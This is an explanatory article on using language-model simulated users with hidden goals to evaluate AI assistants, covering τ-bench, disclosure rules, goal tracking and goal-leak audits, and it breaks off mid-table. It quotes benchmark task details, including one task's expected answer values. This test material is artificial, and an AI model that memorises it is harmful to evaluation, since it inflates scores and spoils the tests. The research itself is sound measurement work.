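# Simulated users with hidden goals as graders of interactive assistance

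## What the test consists of and where it came from

A simulated user is a language model that plays a person who wants something from an AI assistant. It writes to the assistant as a customer, a student or an office worker might, and afterward a rater decides whether that person would have got what they wanted. Developers use simulated users because real ones are slow and expensive. For *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) paid 107 crowd workers to hold 909 conversations with nine assistants. The conversations averaged more than 20 minutes, and collecting them cost about $10,000. They estimate that a simulated version costs less than 3 percent as much.

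The simulated user in these tests has a written goal, with constraints and preferences, that the assistant never sees.

### Why the goal has to be hidden

Most tests of language models last a single turn. The tester writes a prompt that contains everything the task requires, the model answers, and a grader marks the answer. This works well for measuring how a model carries out a complete request, but it can't show whether the model would have found out what a person wanted, because the prompt already includes that information. Leaving something out of the prompt doesn't help much, because nobody is there to answer a clarifying question, and a model that asks one has failed to answer. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) made a similar complaint in *τ-bench* about existing benchmarks for tool-using assistants, which supplied all the information upfront.

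Hiding the goal from the assistant and adding a simulated user who knows it makes the missing ability measurable. Dou and colleagues call this arrangement information asymmetry and treat it as essential, since an assistant that knew everything the user knew could finish the job without talking to the user. They also think it is more realistic, because people tend to explain themselves bit by bit and form many of their instructions only after seeing a first attempt.

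### Three roles and a loop

Their problem statement names three parties, each with its own view of the conversation.

| Role | Symbol | What it works from | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated user | πᵤ | private information Iᵤ, a message style Sᵤ, the conversation so far | the next user message |
| Assistant | πₐ | its own information Iₐ, the conversation so far, the newest user message | a reply |
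| Rater | πᵣ | the finished conversation, or an outcome o taken from it | a verdict |

At turn t, the simulated user reads Iᵤ, Sᵤ and the history Hₜ₋₁, and writes a message. The assistant reads Iₐ, the same history and the new message, and replies. Both messages join the history, and the loop repeats until the conversation ends at some turn T and the rater takes over. The two speakers share only the history, so the assistant can learn about Iᵤ only from the user's messages.

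The rater can be a language model, a plain metric, a person, or the simulated user itself. The problem statement gives the rater the conversation or its outcome and doesn't specify whether it also reads Iᵤ. In practice, the rater usually needs the private goal or something derived from it. For example, it can't check whether an email meets a word limit without knowing the limit.

### An invented example: the farewell email

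In an invented example, an office worker wants to send a goodbye email to a colleague, Ruth, who is losing her job in a round of layoffs. The private goal requires the email to stay under 120 words, have a subject line, not mention the layoffs, include one memory the two of them share, and sound informal. The simulator also has the memory (they once missed the last train home from a trade fair in Leeds), since a good assistant will ask for one. Its opening message reads: "Ruth's one of the people they're laying off, Friday's her last day. Can you write her a goodbye email from me?"

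In a good conversation, the assistant asks before drafting whether there is a moment with Ruth worth mentioning, how long and how formal the email should be, and whether to bring up the layoffs. The simulator answers only those questions. The email should mention the train in Leeds, stay under 120 words, sound casual, and leave out the layoffs. The assistant then writes a chatty 85-word email with the subject line "Next time we check the timetable", and the email meets all five requirements.

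In a bad conversation, the assistant immediately drafts a polished 210-word email with a subject line, some regret about "the recent restructuring" and thanks for "so many great projects together". The simulator replies that this is too long and a bit stiff. The assistant loosens the tone and trims the email to 140 words, but it keeps the mention of the restructuring and adds no real memory. The simulator says thanks and ends the conversation. The final email meets two of the five requirements, the subject line and the tone.

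A grader who saw only the opening message and the second email would have little reason to mark the email down, because it is fluent, kind and on topic. The requirements also differ in what they test, since almost any assistant will add a subject line unprompted, but none could guess the detail about the train. If the simulator had listed all five requirements in its first message, the careless assistant would probably have done as well as the careful one.

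### From assigned scenarios to language models

Evaluators gave users goals in advance long before language models could play the user. In the 1990s they tested spoken-dialogue programs that answered questions about things like train times. One common method compared a program's replies with a set of reference answers, which tied the score to one way of running the conversation. *PARADISE* (Walker, Litman and colleagues, 1997) separated what a conversation had to achieve from how it got there. People carried out assigned scenarios, such as finding an evening train from Torino to Milano. Each scenario had a key, a small table of attributes and values (departure city, arrival city, part of the day, departure time). Evaluators compared this key with the values the user and the program had exchanged.

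Their measure of success was the kappa coefficient, κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E)), where P(A) is the share of values that match the key and P(E) the share that would match by chance. They then counted costs, such as the number of utterances and the number spent repairing misunderstandings, and asked the users how satisfied they were. A regression on the satisfaction ratings supplied the weights in a single formula:

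performance = α·N(κ) − Σ wᵢ·N(cᵢ)

Here cᵢ is a cost, wᵢ its weight, α the weight on success, and N puts every quantity on a common scale. In an illustration with made-up figures, a cautious program that confirmed everything got more of the values right than a brisk one (κ of 0.777 against 0.555), but its users liked it less. The regression gave repairs a weight of 0.78 and success only 0.40, so the brisk program scored higher overall, though the difference was not statistically significant.

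Task completion and user satisfaction were thus already separate measurements. Walker and colleagues conceded that their success score did not distinguish a good solution from a merely correct one, such as an express train from a local. Researchers later applied the method to working systems for email, voice dialing and train timetables. According to the *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019), the method could predict users' ratings but could not distinguish between groups of users.

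PARADISE needed people for every conversation. Programs that imitated users existed by then, but the earliest were crude. According to *Reliable LLM-based User Simulator for Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems* (Sekulić, Terragni and colleagues, 2024), one from 1997 chose each user action from the system's actions alone, so it could not stick to a goal. *Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System* (Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues, 2007) introduced the remedy that caught on, which was to give the simulated user a goal made of two lists. One list contains constraints the user insists on (a bar, serving beer, in the center of town), and the other contains requests for information the user wants (its name, address and phone number).

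The simulator turns these lists into an agenda, a stack of things still to say with "goodbye" at the bottom. On each turn it takes one or more items off the top. If the system mishears and proposes a wine bar, a correction such as "no, beer please" goes on top of the stack and comes out next. If the system names a suitable bar and its street, the simulator drops its requests for the name and address and has only the phone number left to ask for. *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023) points out that this design is a probabilistic framework, though it is often misclassified in the literature as rule-based. Sekulić and colleagues, for example, class it with the rule-based methods. The confusion is understandable because builders often set the probabilities by hand.

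Schatzmann and colleagues used the simulator to train a dialogue system over about 60,000 simulated conversations, giving it 20 points for success and subtracting one for every turn. They then tested the trained system with 40 people. It recommended a correct venue in 145 of 160 conversations, or 90.6 percent, even though the speech recognizer had a word error rate of nearly 30 percent. This is good evidence that the simulator is useful for training, but it shows little about whether the simulator can grade a system, because the test used people instead.

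With language models, developers no longer need to write the user's side as dialogue acts and probabilities. Sekulić and colleagues state the goal in ordinary English (a cheap Indian restaurant in the center, a table for two at eight) and have the model produce each message from the goal and the conversation so far. This makes the wording more varied and removes the need to write rules, but it also introduces a new kind of error. An agenda-based simulator draws its messages from a stack built from its goal, while a language model can add a preference that isn't in the goal, omit one that is, or go off topic. Sekulić and colleagues trained their simulator on real dialogues largely to reduce these errors.

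### τ-bench and τ²-bench

Much of the recent evidence on simulated users comes from a family of tests that Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, began publishing in June 2024. In the original τ-bench, a language model (GPT-4 at first) plays the customer in 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. The assistant has a written policy it must follow and tools for reading and changing the company's database. It can't see the instruction given to the simulated customer or the expected result, and the customer can't see the assistant's tool calls.

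In one task from Yao and colleagues, the simulator is instructed to play Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can't do both the return and the exchanges, she prefers whichever saves more money, but she wants to hear both amounts. She is in debt, sad and very brief. The shop's policy allows one return or one exchange per delivered order, so the assistant has to discover the conflict, work out both amounts, tell her, and carry out the return, which saves more. The assistant passes if that return is the only change to the database and its messages contain 54.04 and 41.64.

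This is a state check, in which a program compares the final database with the expected one and no model judges the result. The score is the product of two yes-or-no results, one for the database and one for the required information, so a failure on either gives zero. The method only works if each instruction leads to exactly one correct outcome. The designers therefore drafted each instruction, ran an assistant on it, read the conversation, removed any ambiguity they found and tried again. They ran every retail task more than 40 times and examined the ones that assistants rarely or never solved. Some ambiguity remained. Of 40 GPT-4o failures that they examined by hand, four came from a typo or an unclear instruction.

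Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the check can pass an assistant that breaks the policy, for example by processing a return without asking the customer to confirm. The check's reliability also depends on the conversation that precedes it. In one of their examples, the simulated customer approves a lamp without checking that it has the features she asked for, and the assistant fails. They argue that real customers are careless too and that the assistant should cope with this.

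Because the simulator words its messages differently on each run, τ-bench also measures consistency. Its pass^k score is the chance that an assistant succeeds on all k attempts at the same task. An assistant that succeeds in three runs out of four has a pass^1 of 0.75 but a pass^2 of 0.5, since half of the possible pairs of runs contain two successes. In 2024, GPT-4o solved 61 percent of retail tasks on a single attempt, but under 25 percent when it had to succeed on all eight attempts.

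τ²-bench followed in June 2025 and gave the simulated user something to do. In its new telecom domain the customer has a faulty phone, which exists as a small program with 30 functions of its own, and only the customer can operate it. The assistant might have to get the customer to turn off airplane mode and then reseat the SIM card. Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, assembled 2,285 such tasks automatically from 15 groups of basic faults and kept 114. The check at the end asks whether the phone works. Instructions now list separately what the customer knows and does not know, and a general prompt tells the simulator to disclose information progressively, waiting for the assistant to ask. That sentence is a disclosure rule, an instruction about when each part of the private goal may come out.

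Barres and colleagues also ran the telecom tasks without a user. The assistant received a ticket describing the problem and operated the phone itself. Adding the user lowered the success rate of GPT-4.1 by 18 percentage points and that of o4-mini, another OpenAI model, by 25. This drop combines the difficulty of finding out what is wrong with the difficulty of talking someone through a repair, so it does not measure the effect of a hidden goal alone.

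Sierra's *𝜏-knowledge* page reports that leading models now routinely pass 80 percent of the airline, retail and telecom tasks. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, released in March 2026, corrected faulty tasks in those domains and added voice calls and a banking domain with 698 internal documents, where GPT-5.5 has scored 37.4 percent. Other groups keep adapting the design. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version, compares itself with another Japanese adaptation that gives its simulated user a different system prompt. It attributes more failed runs to its own simulator than to the other's, especially in retail. On the retail tasks, Kimi-K3 scored 49 percent in one version and 69 in the other, while gpt-oss-120b scored 76 and 63 respectively.

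The design also suits checks of the simulator itself, because a researcher can replace the language model playing the customer with a person and leave the assistant, the tasks and the database check unchanged. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) did this with 451 people on all 165 tasks in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) also used τ-bench to examine whether simulated users can stand in for human ones. τ-bench cannot represent a task like the farewell email, which has countless acceptable results and no database to compare, so a rater has to read and judge the email.

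### What a result has to survive

If an assistant scores 80 percent on a few hundred tasks like the farewell email, a reader needs answers to three questions before believing the score.

A faithful simulator has two properties, either of which can be present without the other. Role fidelity means that it pursues the goals in its instructions, and behavioral realism means that it talks and reacts as an office worker in that position would.

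If the simulated user leaks information by mentioning the Leeds train before the assistant has asked about memories, the assistant gets credit for a question it never asked.

The simulated user's verdict may not match a real person's. The office worker who has to send the email might reject a draft that meets all five requirements, or be happy with one that runs to 125 words.

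## Writing the private goal and holding the simulated user to it

The private goal can specify, before the conversation starts, whether a 125-word email is short enough. If the goal is only "a short, friendly goodbye email", the simulator has to decide on every run what counts as short, so two runs of the same task may test different things.

### The parts of a goal

*Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI* (Mehri, Yang and colleagues, 2025) divides a user's goal into five kinds of content. A task objective is what the user wants done, such as booking a flight. A requirement is a condition on the task, such as including one checked bag. A preference is flexible, such as wanting an aisle seat but accepting a window seat. The user profile contains facts about the person, including their mood, and the user policy specifies how the simulator should behave, for example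 by revealing little about itself.

A usable goal also needs a list of what the user does not know, because a language model tends to make up missing details. In one example, the goal states that the customer doesn't have their credit card details, but the simulator invents some when the booking requires them. The goal should also say what the user will settle for. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a test of assistants that operate phone apps, includes 13 tasks in which the user's preferred option is unavailable. The assistant then has to find out whether a substitute will do or it should stop.

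Designers disagree about when the simulated user should end the conversation. *Mind2Dialogue* (2026) prompts the simulator to end it when the goal is met, when frustration peaks or when the user has nothing left to ask. In *Agentic Persona Control and Task State Tracking for Realistic User Simulation* (2026), the conversation ends once the simulator has recorded the task as complete. This prevents early exits, but it gives the simulated user no way to quit in frustration when the assistant can't help.

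Here is the farewell-email goal written out in full, with a preference and a few instructions that the short version lacked.

| Part | Instruction to the simulator |
|---|---|
| Outcome | A goodbye email to Ruth that you can send by Friday |
| Hard constraints | Under 120 words; a subject line; no mention of the layoffs; one memory the two of you share; an informal tone |
| Preference | The memory near the beginning, though elsewhere will do |
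| Facts you know | Ruth is losing her job and leaves on Friday; you and she once missed the last train home from a trade fair in Leeds |
| Facts you don't know | Where Ruth is going next. If the assistant asks, say you don't know |
| Acceptable result | Any draft that meets all five constraints. 125 words is too long |
| Disclosure | Answer what the assistant asks. If a draft falls short, name at most two things that bother you. Mention Leeds only if the assistant asks for a memory |
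| Stopping | End when a draft is acceptable, or after the second one that isn't |

The last row explains why the simulator left the bad conversation after a second failed draft. Without that row, a reader of the transcript couldn't tell whether the user had run out of patience or the simulator had stopped accounting for the layoffs.

Hidden details should also be hard to guess, as the train is. Where possible, Ning and colleagues chose hidden values that differ from the app's pre-filled defaults, so an assistant is unlikely to succeed by accepting the defaults.

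### Where goals come from

Experts can write goals by hand. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had human annotators write profiles of 56 users and more than 2,000 preferences for *VitaBench 2.0*, a test of assistants that order food and book services and travel. The researchers did not trust language models to produce realistic users unaided. Writing profiles by hand is slow, and the users can only be as varied as the annotators' ideas of them. *UserSWE* (2026), a test of coding assistants, tries to correct for this by using real sessions to set how often each persona appears. The mix of users is then realistic, but the authors still decided how each type behaves.

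A program can also assemble goals from a database. The pipeline in *ARGUS* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a general intent, fills in real items and values, and works out the correct actions and final state, so each goal comes with the expected answer for a state check. Goals made this way may be too plain. The goals in MultiWOZ, a collection of dialogues about topics such as hotels and restaurants, mostly list objectives and requirements, and Mehri and colleagues found that even a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, handled more than 95 percent of them. They built MultiWOZ Challenge, a harder set of 150 goals with added profiles, policies and preferences.

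Ning and colleagues combined the two approaches. Coding agents drafted 188 tasks from the apps' data. Eight reviewers then checked whether each detail missing from the request was in the user's history or could come only from the user. Two more people carried out the tasks on the simulated phone. Only 130 tasks remained, partly because the reviewers removed duplicates.

Recorded sessions are the best source for how people phrase their requests. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) compares real users of coding assistants with simulated ones. The real users report a symptom or paste in an error message ("it isnt compatabile"), while the simulated user does part of the assistant's job by diagnosing the fault in the code and saying how to fix it. A designer who knows how to program could easily make the same mistake when writing a goal.

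### When a reaction becomes a trait

When a simulated user is based on a real session, the user's annoyance with one assistant can also be mistaken for a permanent trait. Suppose that a real office worker received a 300-word draft, wrote "shorter please", got 280 words back and wrote "SHORTER". A language model summarizing this session might describe the user as impatient and fussy about length. A simulator built from that summary would then complain even to an assistant whose first draft has 85 words, penalizing a better assistant for the original one's mistake.

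*SWE-WhatIf* (2026) replays recorded coding sessions with other assistants in place of the original. If the recorded user objected to a change that the new assistant never makes, the simulated user has no reason to object. The simulator therefore stores the user's intents with conditions attached. After each assistant turn, it checks whether the conditions of any blocked intents now hold and whether the assistant has satisfied the intents already raised. It updates their states before generating the user's next message. In the email example, "impatient" would become "asks for a shorter version if the draft has 120 words or more".

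Extraction prompts differ in how well they guard against the error. *Controllable User Simulation* (2026) tells the extracting model to treat the assistant's behavior as the environment the user is reacting to, and to record which action caused frustration. *TRACER* (2026) forbids describing the user as active or passive, or mentioning whether they left a phone number. This rule keeps the outcome of the old conversation out of the profile, but it also discards real differences between people.

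*Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) seems more at risk of overgeneralizing. Its prompt requires a description of the user's stable tendencies, including how they give feedback, based on a single conversation and without references to particular moments. The prompt does separate the task from the user's behavior, but a complaint about one bad draft can only be recorded as a general habit. Conditional rules seem better because they record what caused the annoyance, although one session rarely shows whether the same thing would annoy the user again.

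### Choosing a disclosure rule

The same goal gives a different test under each disclosure rule. The table shows when the Leeds train would come up in the farewell-email task.

| Rule | When the simulated user mentions the train |
|---|---|
| Everything at the start | In the opening message |
| Progressive release | In some later message that the simulator picks |
| Answer only what is asked | When the assistant asks about shared memories |
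| Release earned by conduct | After the assistant has responded well to what the user has already said |
| Preferences never shown | Only if the designer prepared a reply that contains it |

If the simulated user tells the assistant everything at the start, nothing can leak later, but the task no longer tests whether the assistant asks. These runs are useful as a control. Comparing them with runs of the same tasks under a tighter disclosure rule shows how much worse the assistant does when it has to find things out.

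Revealing the hidden goal gradually is closer to ordinary use. According to *PersonaForge* (2026), which builds its conversations from real queries, people reveal constraints over several turns and correct the assistant as partial results appear. Its simulator selects which hidden intent to reveal at each turn. However, an assistant can then learn the constraints by waiting, so a good result doesn't show that it asked about them.

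In iPrefBench the simulator answers what the assistant asks and volunteers nothing. Each hidden detail is either inferable from the user's activity history or "ask-only", known only to the simulated user. For example, the assistant can find the user's usual restaurant in the history but must ask for tomorrow's party size. This split lets Ning and colleagues score the assistant's questions as well as the result. Recall is the share of ask-only details that the assistant asked for, and precision is the share of its requests that obtained a new ask-only detail. Claude Opus 5, the strongest of the seven models they tested, completed 91.6 percent of the required actions but fully succeeded on only 47.7 percent of tasks, with a recall of about 44 percent. Telling assistants to clarify before acting could raise recall substantially while lowering precision.

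In a manual check of 89 exchanges, 86 of the simulator's replies were well grounded and of the right scope. In one of the three failures, the simulator gave the time of a restaurant booking when the assistant had asked only for the date, the party size and the restaurant. A real person might well do the same, which is the main argument against such a strict rule.

#### Making the assistant earn it

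In *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) argue that if the simulated user is cooperative, an emotional companionship chatbot can score by asking many questions without making the user willing to talk. Their simulator, first used in *CompanionBench* (2026), has an inventory of things the user might say, sorted into surface facts, feelings and deep vulnerabilities. A hidden level from 0 to 4 determines how deep its disclosures may go.

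- At levels 0 and 1, the simulated user may share only surface facts.
- An accurate reflection of what the user feels raises the level to 2, which permits feelings.
- Keeping this up for at least two exchanges in a row raises it to 3.
- Level 4 permits the deepest material. To reach it, the assistant must also have received a disclosed feeling without dodging it or lecturing.
- Judging or lecturing lowers the level by one and makes the simulated user guarded about the subject.
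- A bland reply drops any higher level to 1. From level 3 or 4 this costs more than a lecture, but it doesn't make the user guarded.

The simulated user can stay silent about something it is allowed to say. Liu and colleagues generated conversations that follow these rules and trained the simulator on them together with real ones. They then paired each persona with a good assistant and with one that mishandles the persona's sensitivities, and measured the difference in how often the persona talked about its feelings, on a scale from −1 to 1. In English, an untrained 235-billion-parameter model scored 0.14, and training raised the score to 0.68. A simulator trained only on real conversations barely learned the behavior, scoring 0.08 in Chinese, compared with 0.61 for one trained only on the generated conversations.

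The rule also affected how the assistants ranked. Removing the details of the gate from the training data moved at least one of 12 companion systems three places in the ranking, compared with one place when the original run was repeated with a new random seed. No system's score changed detectably. These results don't establish which ranking is right.

Evidence that people follow such a ladder is thin. In 999 real sessions, deep material came up more often after the gate would have opened, but the gate did not reliably predict how deep a person eventually went. An apparent link between the two shrank from 0.49 to 0.15, with an interval that included zero, when separate calls to the judging model rated the user and the assistant. Liu and colleagues therefore call the gate a specification and not a description of human disclosure. They note that people may open up to an AI more readily than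 the ladder assumes.

#### A simulator that doesn't know

Chen and colleagues do the most to prevent leaks, because they never give the simulator the user's preferences. It works through a prepared to-do list and gives only minimal feedback, and the assistant has to infer the preferences from past conversations and orders. Some preferences are conditional. For example, one user has said that strong coffee is fine in the morning but not in the afternoon, and now wants a coffee ordered for a meeting on the 26th. The assistant should ask when the meeting is, and the simulator is scripted to reply, "The meeting is in the afternoon."

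A simulator can't reveal information it was never given, but it also can't say anything useful about a preference for which the designer didn't prepare a reply, and it can't judge the result. In VitaBench 2.0, a second model judges the result using a list of criteria. This design suits tests of memory. The farewell email has no history to search, so it is more natural for the simulator to answer only what is asked, provided that it obeys this rule. The next section examines whether it does.

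### How simulated users drift from their goals

A simulated user can stop following even a carefully written goal during the conversation. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Speaks Louder*, describe simulated users that accept an answer even though it breaks a constraint they stated earlier. If the simulator also grades the assistant, the mistake goes unrecorded. The paper's remedy is to tell the simulator on each turn which of six actions to perform, such as supplying information, correcting the assistant or accepting the answer. After training, the simulator performed the requested action 86.6 percent of the time, compared with 62.3 percent for the best earlier purpose-built simulator. This method still requires some way to choose the action that fits the goal.

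Mehri and colleagues read about 50 conversations in which two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, played the user. Of the failures they found, 33 percent were confusions, such as returning two items when the goal was to return one and exchange the other. Another 23 percent contradicted the goal outright, and 21 percent were conversations that the simulator ended too soon or never ended. In the rest, the simulator ran out of turns (12 percent) or gave one part of the goal too much weight (11 percent).

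### User Goal State Tracking

Their remedy, User Goal State Tracking, keeps a written record of where the simulated user stands. It begins with a language model (GPT-4o in their tests) splitting the goal into separate parts and labeling each as one of the five kinds. After every exchange, a second model updates the status of each part by fixed rules:

- Profile and policy parts start as "aligned". A single contradiction makes them "misaligned" for the rest of the conversation.
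- Preferences start as "misaligned" and become "aligned" once the user expresses them.
- Objectives and requirements start as "incomplete" and can move to "attempted" and then "complete". "Attempted" covers cases where the user did enough but the assistant or the system got in the way, and it counts as a success for the simulator.

The simplest way to use the record is to show it to the simulator before each message. This takes extra model calls on every turn, so Mehri and colleagues also trained small models to do the tracking themselves. They had Llama 3.3 70B hold 1,000 conversations with the record in view, writing out its reasoning about what remained to be done, and fine-tuned the small models on the results. They then trained the small models with reinforcement learning, giving each message half a point for each of the five kinds of goal part it was consistent with.

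The table gives the average share of goal parts that the simulator got right, in percent, on the τ-bench domains and MultiWOZ Challenge.

| Simulator | τ-bench airline | τ-bench retail | MultiWOZ Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, goal in prompt only | 81.8 | 82.8 | 72.9 |
| The same, shown the record each turn | 87.2 | 85.8 | 71.6 |
| The same, after fine-tuning | 87.4 | 83.9 | 73.7 |
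| The same, after reinforcement learning | 91.2 | 85.7 | 80.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, goal in prompt only | 90.6 | 87.5 | 83.3 |

Training thus brings a small model close to one almost nine times its size, but the averages hide low policy scores. The untrained 8B model got at least 97 percent of objectives right in both τ-bench domains but only 41 percent of policy parts in airline and 37 percent in retail. Training raised the policy scores to 62 and 47 percent. Simulated users mostly pursue their goals but much less often follow instructions about how to behave, which include disclosure rules. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, because a single violation permanently fails a policy part. The human annotators also agreed with the tracking model least often on policy, at 72.7 percent, compared with 85.7 percent overall.

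The rule for preferences is poorly suited to testing whether an assistant asks about them. A simulator that states every preference in its first message counts as having "aligned" them all, so the method rewards giving preferences away unless the goal includes a policy against it. The reward and the evaluation also use the same tracking scheme, so some of the gain may come from the simulator getting better at satisfying the tracker.

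### ARGUS

Zheng and colleagues return to the 2007 agenda, a stack of things the user still has to say, but have a language model manage it. A parser turns the written goal into a profile and a stack of tasks, some with conditions. On each turn, the model first updates the stack. It can only push a new item on top, pop a finished one, modify an item when something the assistant said triggers a condition, or wait. It then writes the message, focusing on the top item but with the rest of the stack in view. For example, if an assistant asked for an order number in the middle of a return, supplying the number would go on top and the return would stay underneath.

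Their checklist has 12 yes-or-no criteria in four groups: faithfulness to the goal, adherence to policy, progress, and format. A conversation passes a group only if it meets every criterion in it. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the four pass rates,

score = 4 / (1/S₁ + 1/S₂ + 1/S₃ + 1/S₄),

which falls sharply if any one of them is low. On corrected τ-bench retail tasks with Qwen3 235B as the simulated user, ARGUS scored 91.3 percent, the benchmark's own simulator 73.1 and User Goal State Tracking 63.1. Across the models tested on retail, constraint violations fell to 21.7 percent, from between 39.3 and 46.6 percent with the other methods. The advantage depends on the model's skill with the stack operations. On MultiWOZ, an 8-billion-parameter model did no better with ARGUS than without it (76.0 against 76.5), although the same model reached 87.7 after training.

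These figures somewhat favor Zheng and colleagues' simulator, because they designed both it and the checklist. Qwen3 235B also played the assistant and scored the checklist. Zheng and colleagues compared the scores with expert judgments, but they were the experts themselves.

Illusory successes, in which the assistant passes although the simulated user broke its instructions, matter more to anyone reading a benchmark result. They made up between 48.1 and 60.6 percent of successes with the other simulators and 33.6 percent with ARGUS. Typically, the simulated user gave away information too early or gave in when the assistant struggled. Even so, a more faithful simulator doesn't always lower the assistant's score, because a simulated user that breaks its instructions can also make a task impossible. With Qwen3 235B playing the user, switching to ARGUS raised the success rate in retail from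 50.4 to 64.4 percent and lowered it in airline from 47.2 to 42.4 percent.

ARGUS needs goals that break down into structured tasks, and Zheng and colleagues have not tested it on open-ended conversations. An error in the parsing or in the stack also passes straight into the message.

### Stopping where a person would

A tracker can establish that a goal is unmet, but people have to judge whether a person would have stopped there anyway. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) ran a small pilot on this in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, while testing REVOIR, their method for deciding when an assistant should ask a question. Their simulated user asks an ambiguous question, such as who played Santa in a film with several remakes, and knows which version it means. After each answer, it either accepts or sends a correction. Nine people read logged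 conversations along with the intended meaning, imagined themselves as the user, and said whether the last answer would have satisfied them.

| | Simulator accepted | Simulator rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person satisfied | 64 | 10 | 74 |
| Person not satisfied | 7 | 8 | 15 |
| Total | 71 | 18 | 89 |

The simulator and the people agreed in 72 of 89 cases (81 percent), but a simulator that accepted every answer would have agreed in 74. Corrected for chance with the kappa formula that PARADISE used, the agreement is about 0.37. People agreed with 90 percent of the simulator's acceptances but with only 8 of its 18 rejections (44 percent, with an interval of 25 to 66 percent). The sample is small, and the annotators were judging answers to questions they had never wanted to ask.

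This simulator errs mostly by being too strict, which lengthens conversations and makes assistants look worse than they are. But in six of the ten cases where it rejected an answer that people accepted, the answer did conflict with the intended meaning, so the simulator had kept to its goal more closely than the people playing the same user.

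## Measuring and limiting leaks of the goal

A leak usually ends in a pass, so it is less likely to be noticed than a wrongly rejected good answer, where the failed task gives someone a reason to read the conversation. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) describes a phone-repair conversation in which the simulated customer opens with a name and phone number, although its instructions say to wait until the assistant asks. The assistant then completes the repair and passes. It might well have asked for both details and earned the same score, but the conversation contains no evidence that it would have asked, which is what hiding the goal was meant to test.

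The problem also occurs outside customer service. *State-Aware Virtual Patient Simulation for Training Psychiatrists in Challenging Clinical Scenarios* (2026) lists oversharing among the most common problems with simulated patients.

### Kinds of leak

Jain and Sandhu distinguish three kinds of leak. They count the opposite fault, withholding something the assistant asked for, as missed information.

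| Fault | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Volunteering an unasked fact | Asked how long the email should be, the simulator also mentions the Leeds train |
| Reciting the instruction | The opening message lists all five requirements for the email |
| Giving away the diagnosis | A customer with a faulty phone reports that airplane mode is on, instead of saying there is no signal |
| Withholding | Asked for a shared memory, the simulator tells the assistant to write whatever seems best |

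A simulated user that volunteers a fact saves the assistant one question, but a simulated user that recites its instructions turns the test back into a single-turn test with everything in the prompt. A simulator can also reveal a diagnosis that isn't in its instructions, because the underlying model knows a lot about phones. The simulated programmers who diagnosed their own bugs leaked information in the same way.

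A simulator that withholds information makes assistants look worse than they are, but an audit that counted only leaks would give a perfect score to a simulator that never said anything useful. Liu and colleagues avoid this problem in their measure for companionship chatbots, which subtracts a persona's openness with a clumsy assistant from its openness with a good one. A simulator that always or never opens up therefore scores zero.

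### The farewell email with a leak

Suppose the simulator in the farewell-email task gives away three of its five private items in its opening message: "Ruth's one of the people they're laying off, Friday's her last day. Can you write her a goodbye email from me? Under 120 words, nothing about the layoffs, and put in the time we missed the last train home from Leeds."

The careless assistant from the earlier example asks nothing and writes a short, rather stiff draft with a subject line. The simulator complains about the stiffness, as its disclosure rule permits, and the assistant loosens the tone. A log of the five items looks like this:

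| Private item | When it came out | What prompted it | Leak? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 120 words | Opening message | Nothing | Yes |
| No mention of the layoffs | Opening message | Nothing | Yes |
| The Leeds train | Opening message | Nothing | Yes |
| Informal tone | Second message | A stiff draft | No |
| Subject line | Never | The draft already had one | No |

The leak rate is the number of leaked items divided by the number of private items, here 3/5, or 60 percent. The assistant's first draft meets four requirements, three because the simulator stated them and one by default. The second draft meets all five. Without the leak, the same assistant met only two, so the leak raised its score from 40 to 100 percent even though it asked no questions. The careful assistant gets 100 percent either way, so the scores no longer distinguish the two assistants.

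The leak rate counts all items equally, but leaking the train matters far more than leaking the subject line would have, so the log should record which items leaked as well as how many.

### What earlier audits counted

Audits of the simulated users in the τ-bench family have focused mainly on errors that hurt the assistant. Barres and colleagues had two annotators review each conversation in a sample and found simulator errors in 40 percent of retail conversations and 47 percent of airline ones. They classed only 12 and 13 percent as critical, meaning that the error kept the assistant from solving the task. Sierra used a similar definition for the banking tasks and found critical errors, such as invented verification details and contradictory constraints, in only 4 of 194 conversations. If a simulator gives away the answer, the assistant can still solve the task, so this kind of audit can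 find very few critical errors in a simulator that leaks a lot.

*SEATauBench* (2026), an adaptation for Southeast Asian languages, labels critical errors that helped the assistant separately from those that hindered it. Its charts combine the two, so they don't show whether the simulated users made the tasks easier or harder.

### UserProxyBench

Jain and Sandhu scored the simulated user separately from the assistant. They kept GPT-5.5 as the assistant and had seven models play the user on 375 tasks from the τ-bench family: 114 in telecom, 50 in airline, 114 in retail and 97 in banking. Each simulator attempted each task once.

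For every task, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote four to eight yes-or-no criteria about the simulated user's behavior. It worked from the private goal, the simulator's general instructions, the user's tools and one sample conversation, and had to quote the instruction behind each criterion. GPT-5.6 Sol then reviewed the criteria for problems such as redundancy or unachievable demands. The final set has 2,141 criteria in four groups: inventing things, leaking, departing from the goal, and missing information. Claude Opus 4.8 graded the conversations without knowing which model had played the user.

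The User Fidelity Score, or UFS, is the share of conversations in which the simulator meets every criterion that applies:

fᵢ = Πⱼ 1{criterion cᵢⱼ passes}

UFS = (1/N) Σᵢ fᵢ

The product makes fᵢ equal to 1 if conversation i passes every criterion and 0 if it fails any. This is a demanding standard, since a simulator that met each of six criteria 95 percent of the time, independently, would have a UFS of only about 74 percent (0.95⁶).

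| Simulated user | Cost per conversation | Assistant's success rate | UFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $0.184 | 78.4% | 77.8% |
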